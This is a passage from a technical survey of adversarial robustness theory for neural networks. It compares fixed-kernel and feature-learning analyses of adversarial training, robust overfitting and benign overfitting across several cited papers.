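where $p=1$ gives an ordinary ReLU neuron. For a unit input, the factor beyond the ReLU output is the cosine between $x$ and $w$, raised to the power $p-1$. It shrinks the output of a neuron that points between several centres.

Comparing the weights shows why this could change what training finds. With power $p$, the averaged neuron needs a weight product of $K_1^{p/2}$, while separate neurons still need a total of $K_1$. Averaging therefore needs less weight for $p=1$, the same amount for $p=2$, and more for larger $p$.

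The network with separate neurons is much more robust when $p\ge2$. An attacker moving $\mu_1$ towards the centre of a negative cluster must cover half the distance between the two centres, $\sqrt2/2\approx0.71$, before the outputs balance. Spreading the perturbation over many negative clusters does not help, because raising small outputs to the power $p$ makes them smaller still. With $p=1$ these small outputs add up, so the network is fragile unless bias terms keep them at zero.

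Min and Vidal prove these radii for the two idealised classifiers. They conjecture that gradient flow finds the averages with ReLU and the separate centres with $p\ge3$, up to some limit. A partial analysis and experiments support this conjecture. *Feature Averaging* proves the ReLU part in its own setting. Min and Vidal also report that shallow networks with the new activation were much more robust than ReLU networks on real datasets.

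### A mismatch between the optimiser and the attack

Adversarial training with gradient descent finds the robust classifier with the smallest Euclidean norm, which may be the wrong choice for an $\ell_\infty$ attack. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, 2024) compares classifiers with small $\ell_2$ or $\ell_1$ norms, using upper bounds on robust test error. Each bound has one term for ordinary learning and another for the attack. The table omits constants and a common factor of $1/\sqrt n$. A sparse vector has $k$ non-zero entries out of $d$.

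| True weights | Inputs | Small $\ell_1$ norm | Small $\ell_2$ norm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| sparse | sparse | $k\sqrt{\log d}+\epsilon k$ | $k+\epsilon\sqrt{kd}$ |
| sparse | dense | $k\sqrt{\log d}+\epsilon k$ | $\sqrt{kd}+\epsilon\sqrt{kd}$ |
| dense | sparse | $d\sqrt{\log d}+\epsilon d$ | $\sqrt{kd}+\epsilon d$ |
| dense | dense | $d\sqrt{\log d}+\epsilon d$ | $d+\epsilon d$ |

In the first row, the two norms do about equally well without an attack, but with $d=10{,}000$ and $k=10$ the attack term is about 32 times as large for the $\ell_2$ norm. The third row favours the $\ell_2$ norm, so a small $\ell_1$ norm is not always better. These are upper bounds, so they suggest which norm does better but don't prove it.

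The training algorithm determines which norm it minimizes. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that adversarial training by steepest descent in a given norm converges to the robust classifier that is smallest in that norm. Coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient at each step, is steepest descent in the $\ell_1$ norm. In the two-input example, it converges to the direction $(1,0)$ for every radius below 0.5, including 0, which is training without adversarial examples.

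The architecture can have the same effect. A diagonal network computes $\sum_j(a_j^2-b_j^2)\,x_j$, so it represents the same functions as a linear model with weights $w_j=a_j^2-b_j^2$. The smallest possible value of $\sum_j(a_j^2+b_j^2)$ for given weights is $\sum_j|w_j|$, so minimising the norm of the parameters minimises the $\ell_1$ norm of $w$.

Tsilivis and colleagues tested this on Gaussian data with different numbers of training examples. Without an attack, the algorithms generalised about equally well. Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, gradient descent on a linear model had a larger gap between robust training and test accuracy than coordinate descent or gradient descent on a diagonal network. In image classification with deep networks, they found evidence that the choice of algorithm affects robustness more as the perturbation radius grows.

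### Which conclusions need the kernel to move

The linear results and their RKHS version hold with a fixed kernel. The penalty for a mismatched norm also arises with a fixed kernel, since the kernel of a linear model never changes. But for most finite networks, the fixed-kernel limit cannot describe the end of training. In a homogeneous network of degree $L$, multiplying the parameters by $c$ multiplies the tangent kernel by $c^{2L-2}$. The parameters grow without limit on the logistic loss, so the kernel eventually grows too if the network has two or more trained layers. A wide network can follow the kernel solution for a long time before moving away from it toward a KKT point of the parameter problem.

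A network can be fragile on clustered data even when its kernel stays fixed. One example is the tangent kernel of an infinitely wide one-hidden-layer ReLU network, with no noise and equally many clusters in each class. For unit inputs with cosine $c$, the kernel is a function $\kappa(c)$ with $\kappa(1)=1$, $\kappa(0)\approx0.16$ and slope $\kappa'(0)=\tfrac12$. By symmetry, the largest-margin function is proportional to $\sum_ky_k\,\kappa(\mu_k\cdot x)$. At a positive centre the sum is about 0.84, and the attack that moves the input along all the centres lowers it at a rate of about $\sqrt K/2$. The prediction therefore changes at a perturbation size of about $1.7/\sqrt K$, which has the same dependence on $K$ as for the averaged network. Adversarial training can correct this without changing the kernel, because for any radius below 0.71 the balls around the centres are disjoint and a robust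 function exists in the RKHS.

The remedies that rely on clean training do need the kernel to move. In high dimension, the slope $\kappa'(0)$ is positive for every power $p$, so with a fixed kernel Min and Vidal's activation changes the constant 1.7 but not the factor $1/\sqrt K$. The larger radius requires neurons that turn towards individual centres. The same applies to diagonal networks, whose tangent kernel is

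$$K(x,x')=4\sum_j(a_j^2+b_j^2)\,x_jx_j'.$$

As training enlarges the parameters on useful coordinates, the kernel gives those coordinates more weight. If the parameters start at equal sizes and the kernel stays fixed, the diagonal network behaves like an ordinary linear model and has the same $\ell_2$ bias.

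## Feature learning: what is learned beyond the fixed kernel

When neurons' weights align with useful directions during training, the tangent kernel changes, and the closed formulas of the kernel regime no longer apply. Theorists who study this case simplify the data instead of the network. They build each input from known components, usually a class-dependent signal and class-independent noise, and calculate how much of each component training adds to each neuron's weights. The drawback is that the data model fixes in advance which patterns an attacker can destroy.

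### Signal, noise and neuron weights

In the simplest model, an input is $x=y\mu+\xi$, where $y=\pm1$ is the label, $\mu$ is a signal vector shared by all examples, and $\xi$ is random noise drawn separately for each example. Patch models split the input into several vectors, like tiles of an image, and put the signal in some patches and noise in the others. A convolutional network applies the same neurons to every patch and adds up their outputs.

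The loss gradient for a neuron's weights is a weighted sum of the training inputs. During clean training the weights therefore always have the form

$$w_t=w_0+a_t\,\mu+\sum_{i=1}^n b_{i,t}\,\xi_i.$$

A large signal coefficient $a_t$ helps on every input, while a large noise coefficient $b_{i,t}$ helps mainly on training example $i$, because in high dimension the noise vectors of different examples are nearly perpendicular. All $n$ examples push $a_t$ up, but only example $i$ pushes $b_{i,t}$, so if signal and noise have the same length, the neuron's response to the signal initially grows $n$ times as fast as its response to any one example's noise.

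Several of these analyses use an activation that behaves like $z^q$ near zero, usually with $q=3$. Its slope grows with $z$, so a neuron that already responds to a pattern learns it faster. For $q=3$ the response $A$ follows $dA/dt=cA^2$, whose solution $A_0/(1-cA_0t)$ stays small for a long time and then grows rapidly near $t=1/(cA_0)$. A modest difference in $c$ between two patterns can therefore decide which one the network learns. In the kernel regime the neurons barely move, so these slopes stay close to their initial values and learning does not accelerate in this way.

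### Removing mixtures from the neurons

*Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) uses a sparse coding model. Each input is $\sum_{j=1}^d z_j M_j$ plus noise, where the features $M_1,\dots,M_d$ are perpendicular unit vectors. Only about $k$ of the features are present in any one input, typically with coefficients $z_j$ of size about $1/\sqrt k$. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of all the $z_j$. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons with thresholds, so a neuron outputs zero when the input barely matches its weights.

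Clean training aligns neurons with individual features, but also adds a little of every other feature to each neuron. These additions, which Allen-Zhu and Li call dense mixtures, build up because every feature is slightly correlated with the label. When neuron $j$ is active, its own feature is always present, but any other feature is present in only a fraction $k/d$ of inputs. Early in training, gradient descent therefore adds roughly $k/d$ as much of each other feature as of the neuron's own.

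Suppose $d=10{,}000$ and $k=100$, and let $s_j=\pm1$ be the sign with which feature $j$ enters the label. With the mixture, the weights of neuron $j$ are

$$w_j=M_j+0.01\,s_j\sum_{i=1}^d s_iM_i.$$

Each extra coefficient is only 1%, but there are 10,000 of them, and together they are as long as $M_j$ itself. If the thresholds silence every neuron whose feature is absent, and we ignore their effect on the other neurons, the network behaves as follows:

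| | Pure neurons | Neurons with the mixture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typical size of the output on a clean input | 1 | 2 |
| Largest change from a perturbation of length 0.02 | 0.2 | 2.0 |

The mixture helps on clean inputs, so clean training builds it up. But a clean input contains only 100 of the 10,000 features, while an attacker can add a tiny amount of all of them and push every active neuron in the harmful direction at once.

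Adversarial training reverses the build-up. The worst perturbation points against the mixture, so each gradient step on perturbed inputs subtracts some of it. In the example, clean inputs increase each extra coefficient at a relative rate of about 0.00008, and the perturbation reduces it at 0.0002. The perturbation barely affects the neuron's own feature, which grows at 0.008. By this rough estimate, the extra coefficients fall to less than a twentieth of their original size before the two effects balance.

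Allen-Zhu and Li prove that adversarial training makes a network robust to every perturbation within a radius at which a cleanly trained network is vulnerable, even if the training attack takes only one gradient step. Their proof starts adversarial training from a cleanly trained network that already has the useful features, so adversarial training only cleans them. This agrees with the ResNet-18 runs in which replacing most of the adversarial epochs with clean ones reduced robust accuracy only slightly.

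They also prove that no linear classifier, low-degree polynomial or tangent kernel of this network can defend against perturbations of the same radius, however it is trained. The label is a linear function of the features, so a linear classifier does well on clean inputs. But it always responds to all 10,000 features, so in the example a perturbation of length 0.02 can change its output by 2, when a typical output is 1. A robust classifier has to ignore small amounts of each feature, which requires a threshold along that feature's own direction. Neurons that keep their random directions respond to a mixture of all the features, so they cannot apply such a threshold.

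This lower bound is compatible with the earlier result that the RKHS of an infinitely wide ReLU network contains a robust function whenever the perturbation balls are disjoint. That function may have a very large norm and only has to be robust around the training points, while the lower bound concerns the kernel of a finite network and its accuracy on new inputs.

Allen-Zhu and Li illustrate the principle with experiments on CIFAR-10. Sparse coding describes small image patches reasonably well, but the features of real images overlap, and the class of a photograph is not a weighted sum of them.

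### Strong features in few patches, weak features in many

In *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, Li and Li (2024) give each class a robust feature $u$ that is strong but appears in few patches, like a cat's ears, and a non-robust feature $v$ that is weak but appears in many, like the texture of its fur. In their simulation, $u$ appears in one patch with strength 2 and $v$ in 15 patches with strength 1. A two-layer convolutional network could classify clean inputs perfectly with either feature.

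Write $A$ and $B$ for the amounts of $u$ and $v$ in a neuron. While both are small and $q=3$, clean training gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt}\propto A^2\sum_{p}\alpha_p^3,\qquad \frac{dB}{dt}\propto B^2\sum_{p}\beta_p^3,$$

where $\alpha_p$ and $\beta_p$ are the strengths of the features in each patch. In the simulation the sums are 8 and 15. If $A$ and $B$ start equal, $B$ takes off after about half the time that $A$ would need, and at that moment $A$ has only about doubled from its tiny starting value. The network then classifies the training set with $v$, the loss falls, and there is little gradient left to learn $u$. An attacker can replace the weak feature of one class with that of another, and Li and Li prove that a perturbation chosen without any knowledge of the network defeats it on nearly every input.

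Adversarial training changes the growth rates. The attack radius is at least as large as the strength of the weak feature $v$ and much smaller than that of the strong feature $u$, so the attack can erase $v$ but only slightly weaken $u$.

1. At the start, both $A$ and $B$ are tiny. The attack is a single gradient step whose length depends on the network's response, so it is also tiny, and $B$ grows as in clean training.
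2. Once the response to $v$ is large enough, the attack step reaches full size and removes $v$ from the training inputs, and $B$ stops growing.
3. The attack can never remove all of $u$, so $A$ keeps growing and eventually overtakes $B$.

In the simulation, the switch came after about 150 of the 1,000 training steps. Until then, clean test accuracy was perfect and robust accuracy was zero. This initial phase depends on the early attack being weak, because an attack that used its full radius from the first step would erase $v$ immediately, and the network would never learn it. Li and Li leave multi-step attacks such as PGD to future work.

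Their theorem also includes a guarantee of robustness against every perturbation within the radius, which looks too strong. The training attack only weakens the features of the correct class, but a different attack could add a small amount of another class's robust feature to every patch. In the simulation, the radius is 1.2 and there are 16 patches, so a network that relies only on robust features could receive $16\times1.2=19.2$ units of evidence for the wrong class and only $2-1.2=0.8$ for the right one. Their general assumptions lead to the same imbalance. Gradient attacks can miss this perturbation because the activation is flat where a feature is absent. The argument for why training shifts from $v$ to $u$ still holds, but it shows robustness only against attacks that remove evidence.

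Li and Li also tested the idea on handwritten digits, SVHN and CIFAR-10. They built "non-robust" versions of the images by matching the internal representation of a cleanly trained network, and "robust" versions by matching that of an adversarially trained one. Cleanly trained networks mostly learned to classify the non-robust versions, while adversarially trained networks did better on the robust ones. Part of this result follows from the setup, because each kind of training is scored on images made with a network trained the same way. Real images also don't divide neatly into two kinds of patches, each with a single feature per class.

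### Learning the signal and memorising the noise

In Li and Li's 2024 model, adversarial training generalises well. In their 2025 paper, they explain how it can fail, starting from the observation that adversarially trained networks do well on new clean images and on perturbed training images, but much worse on perturbed new images.

A network can be robust on its training set with relatively few parameters by acting as an ordinary clean classifier everywhere except inside the perturbation balls around the training points, where it outputs the training label. For $N$ training points of dimension $D$, this adds roughly $ND$ parameters to the clean classifier, or about 154 million for CIFAR-10. Li and Li prove that for some data distributions, a classifier that is robust on new inputs needs a number of parameters exponential in $D$. This is a worst-case result, and nobody knows whether photographs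 require close to that many.

To show that training finds the memorising solution, they analyse a two-layer convolutional network on inputs with one signal patch $\alpha y\mu$, where $\mu$ has length 1, and several noise patches. The attacker may change only the signal patch, only along $\mu$, and by almost its full length. It can leave as little as about $1/\sqrt d$ of the signal, where $d$ is the dimension of a patch. The loss mixes clean and perturbed examples. Training then passes through three phases:

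1. The response to the signal grows until the network classifies clean inputs correctly.
2. Growth of the signal response stalls. Clean examples have little loss left, and perturbed examples contain almost no signal to learn from. With $d=10{,}000$ and $q=3$, a perturbed signal patch produces about a millionth of the output of a clean one.
3. The perturbed examples still have a high loss, and the only part of them that the attack leaves intact is their noise. Each example slowly strengthens the response to its own noise until the network fits it under attack.

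At the end of training, the clean test error and the robust training error are close to zero, but the robust test error is at least about one half. The network takes longer to memorise the noise than to learn the signal because each noise vector occurs in only one example. In the simulation, which has 20 examples and signal and noise of equal length, memorising the noise takes about 20 times as long as learning the signal, according to the formulas.

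The simulated network reached 100% robust accuracy on its training set. On new inputs, its clean accuracy was 98.5% and its robust accuracy was 17.5%. But the simulated attack could remove the whole signal, so no classifier could have exceeded 50% robust accuracy on new inputs. In the theorem, the attacker must leave a small part of the signal, and a network with large enough signal weights would be robust.

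The theorem describes the end of training. It does not show robust test error falling and then rising, so it explains the gap between robust training and test accuracy better than the late deterioration that Rice and colleagues observed. It also depends on the clean part of the loss, because the signal would hardly grow if the network trained on perturbed examples alone. The setup differs most from real data in that the attacker never perturbs the noise, whereas a real attack on an image changes every pixel, including incidental details that a network might memorise.

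When Li and Li made a wide residual network ten times wider, robust training accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 64% to 99.6%. The gap between robust training and test accuracy stayed large at first and shrank gradually at the largest sizes. On handwritten digits, the smallest networks could learn the clean task, but under adversarial training they always predicted the same class.

### Robust overfitting without harm

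Fitting wrong labels does not always reduce robustness. In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhang and Arora (2024) study inputs $x=y\mu+\xi$ in which a small fraction of the labels is wrong. They prove that an adversarially trained two-layer network fits every training label under attack, including the wrong ones, and still has a robust test error close to the rate of wrong labels, the lowest error one could expect. The result requires the attack to be small compared with the signal $\mu$ and the dimension to be far larger than the number of examples.

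A linear classifier shows why this works. Take 100 examples in 20,000 dimensions with a signal of length 10, standard normal noise and 10 wrong labels. The network starts from the zero function, and its first gradient step moves the weights roughly along

$$w=\sum_{i=1}^{100}y_ix_i=80\,\mu+\sum_{i=1}^{100}y_i\xi_i,$$

which has a length of about 1,625.

- On a new input, the signal contributes 8,000 towards the correct class, and the noise adds a random amount with standard deviation 1,625. A perturbation of length 1 lowers the total by 1,625, which still leaves it almost four standard deviations above zero.
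- On a training example with a wrong label, the signal contributes 8,000 against the label, but the example's own noise contributes about 20,000 in favour of it. The classifier fits the wrong label, even under attack.

Perturbations of length up to about 4.9, half the length of the signal, do not change the classification of a typical new input. Fitting noise destroyed robustness in Hao and Zhang's regression setting, where any change in the prediction counts as error. Here the attacker must change the sign of the output, which the strong signal prevents.

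Wang, Zhang and Arora see no conflict between their result and the robust overfitting found in practice, since the result needs particular data and a moderate attack. Image datasets are far from meeting their conditions. The input dimension must exceed a multiple of the squared number of examples. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, that square is 2.5 billion, while each image has 3,072 values. The proof also shows that training is nearly linear and stays close to clean training, so the network learns features only in the limited sense that its weights move far from their initial values. In simulations with 100 examples and up to 18,000 dimensions, the robust test error settled at 10%, the rate of wrong labels, when the signal was strong enough.

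They also question the earlier theorem by Chen, Cao and Gu for linear classifiers, because it does not establish that the trained model has a small robust training error. If that error is not small, the model does not overfit in the robust sense, and the theorem is weaker evidence of harmless overfitting than it seems.

### Three ranges of perturbation for a vision transformer

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, called tokens, and combines them using attention weights, which set how much each token contributes. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified version with one attention layer. One token carries the class signal and the others carry noise. The signals of the two classes are perpendicular and have the same length $\|\mu\|$, and every label is correct.

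The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the length of the signal divided by the typical length of a noise token. Overfitting is harmless if $N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ is large enough, where $N$ is the number of examples, so four times as many examples can make up for a signal half as long. The threshold depends on the perturbation radius $\tau$ allowed for each token, the width $d_h$ of the attention layer and the target training loss $\nu$.

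| Radius per token | Attention weights | Required $N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ | Robust test error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| up to order $\lVert\mu\rVert/\log d_h$ | learn to favour the signal, as in clean training | at least a constant | near zero |
| from there up to order $\lVert\mu\rVert$ | stay nearly equal, so the network acts as a linear model | at least order $1/\nu$ | near zero |
| $\lVert\mu\rVert$ or more | irrelevant | no amount is enough | at least 0.25 |

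In the middle range, perturbations cancel the difference between signal and noise in the updates to the attention layer. The network can still learn through its other weights, but the theorem's training time is longer by a factor equal to the number of tokens. In both of the lower ranges, the bound on the robust test error is

$$\exp\!\Big(-C\,d\,\mathrm{SNR}^2\big(1-\tau/\|\mu\|\big)^2\Big)$$

for some constant $C$.

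The upper limit of the middle range must be below $\|\mu\|$. The two signals are perpendicular, so an attacker can move either of them to their midpoint with a perturbation of length $\|\mu\|/\sqrt2\approx0.71\|\mu\|$. At that radius and above, perturbed inputs from the two classes can be identical, and every classifier has a robust error of at least one half.

Zhang and colleagues ran the simplified network on simulated data with up to 22 examples, 1,024 dimensions and an attack of 5% of the signal length. As predicted, a boundary of the form $N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2=\text{constant}$ separated high from low robust accuracy. The theorem requires a dimension well above $N^2d_h$, which is about 62,000 here, so the prediction seems to hold outside the range the proof covers. The boundary also appeared in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet when the researchers added noise to control the SNR. In an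 ordinary photograph, nobody knows which part is signal, so one cannot use the condition to predict whether a given image dataset will show robust overfitting.

### A different meaning of "mean field"

The term "mean field" has two uses in this literature. In the theory of feature learning, it refers to infinitely wide networks with $1/m$ output scaling, whose neurons still move during training. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2023) use it for the statistics of wide random networks in *Adversarial Training from Mean Field Perspective*. They assume that the weights stay independent and Gaussian, which is plausible only early in training, so their theory does not describe how a network learns features.

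It does describe whether adversarial training can start well. They find that adversarial training shrinks the weights, and that deep, narrow networks without shortcut connections (links that skip layers) cannot be trained adversarially even with careful initialisation, because their gradients vanish, while networks with shortcuts can. They also find that the capacity of a network with $L$ layers of width $N$ is initially proportional to $L$ and falls by a fraction of order $tL/N$ after training time $t$. Depth therefore adds capacity at the start but speeds up its loss, while width slows that loss. In their experiments, width still strongly affected robustness after full training.

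### Comparison with the fixed kernel

| Result for a fixed kernel | With feature learning |
| --- | --- |
| Clean training learns robust patterns early | holds for a signal with memorised noise, reverses for weak features in many patches |
| Training fits the noise of individual examples late | carries over |
| Adversarial training can return to the clean solution | reverses |
| Fitting noisy labels makes a network fragile | reverses when the signal is strong and the dimension is very high |
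| A robust function is flat at the data and can be steep between them | no counterpart |

Tsilivis and Kempe found that the kernel patterns learned first tend to be the robust ones. Li and Li's 2025 model also learns the signal before the noise. Both results have the same cause. Many examples share the signal, which gives it a large eigenvalue in a fixed kernel and a fast growth rate in a trained neuron.

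In the 2024 model, the fragile features are learned first, but this reversal comes from the data. A linear convolutional network, whose kernel never changes, also favours the fragile feature $v$, since its initial update in the simulated example is proportional to $2u+15v$. Feature learning strengthens this preference. The linear network still learns some of $u$, but in the nonlinear network $v$ grows rapidly while $u$ stays near its starting value. The nonlinearity also allows adversarial training to favour $u$. In a linear network, an attacker could outweigh the 2 units of $u$ in the single robust patch by subtracting 1.2 units from each of the 16 patches.

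Clean and adversarial training end with different neurons in Li and Li's two models and in *Feature Purification*, unlike in Fu and Wang's linearised network. This does not prove that the kernel has to change, because Zhang and Li showed that, for smooth kernels, the exact adversarial flow can end at a different function from clean training even when the kernel is fixed. The strongest evidence that changing the kernel matters is the lower bound in *Feature Purification*, where a trained network is robust at a radius where its initial kernel cannot give robustness.

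The results on harmless overfitting reach the opposite conclusion from Hou and colleagues and from Hao and Zhang. No new mechanism is needed to explain this, since the linear classifier above already behaves that way. The conclusions differ because the harmless overfitting results are for classification with a strong signal, and because the training points are so far apart that an attacker cannot move a new input onto one of them.

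The removal of dense mixtures and the failure of attention to learn have no equivalent under a fixed kernel, because both are changes in the features. However, the signal-and-noise models do not describe how smooth the learned function is between neighbouring training points, which is central to Zhang and Li's analysis. They also assume a constant learning rate, so they cannot explain why robust overfitting in Rice and colleagues' experiments began soon after the learning rate fell.
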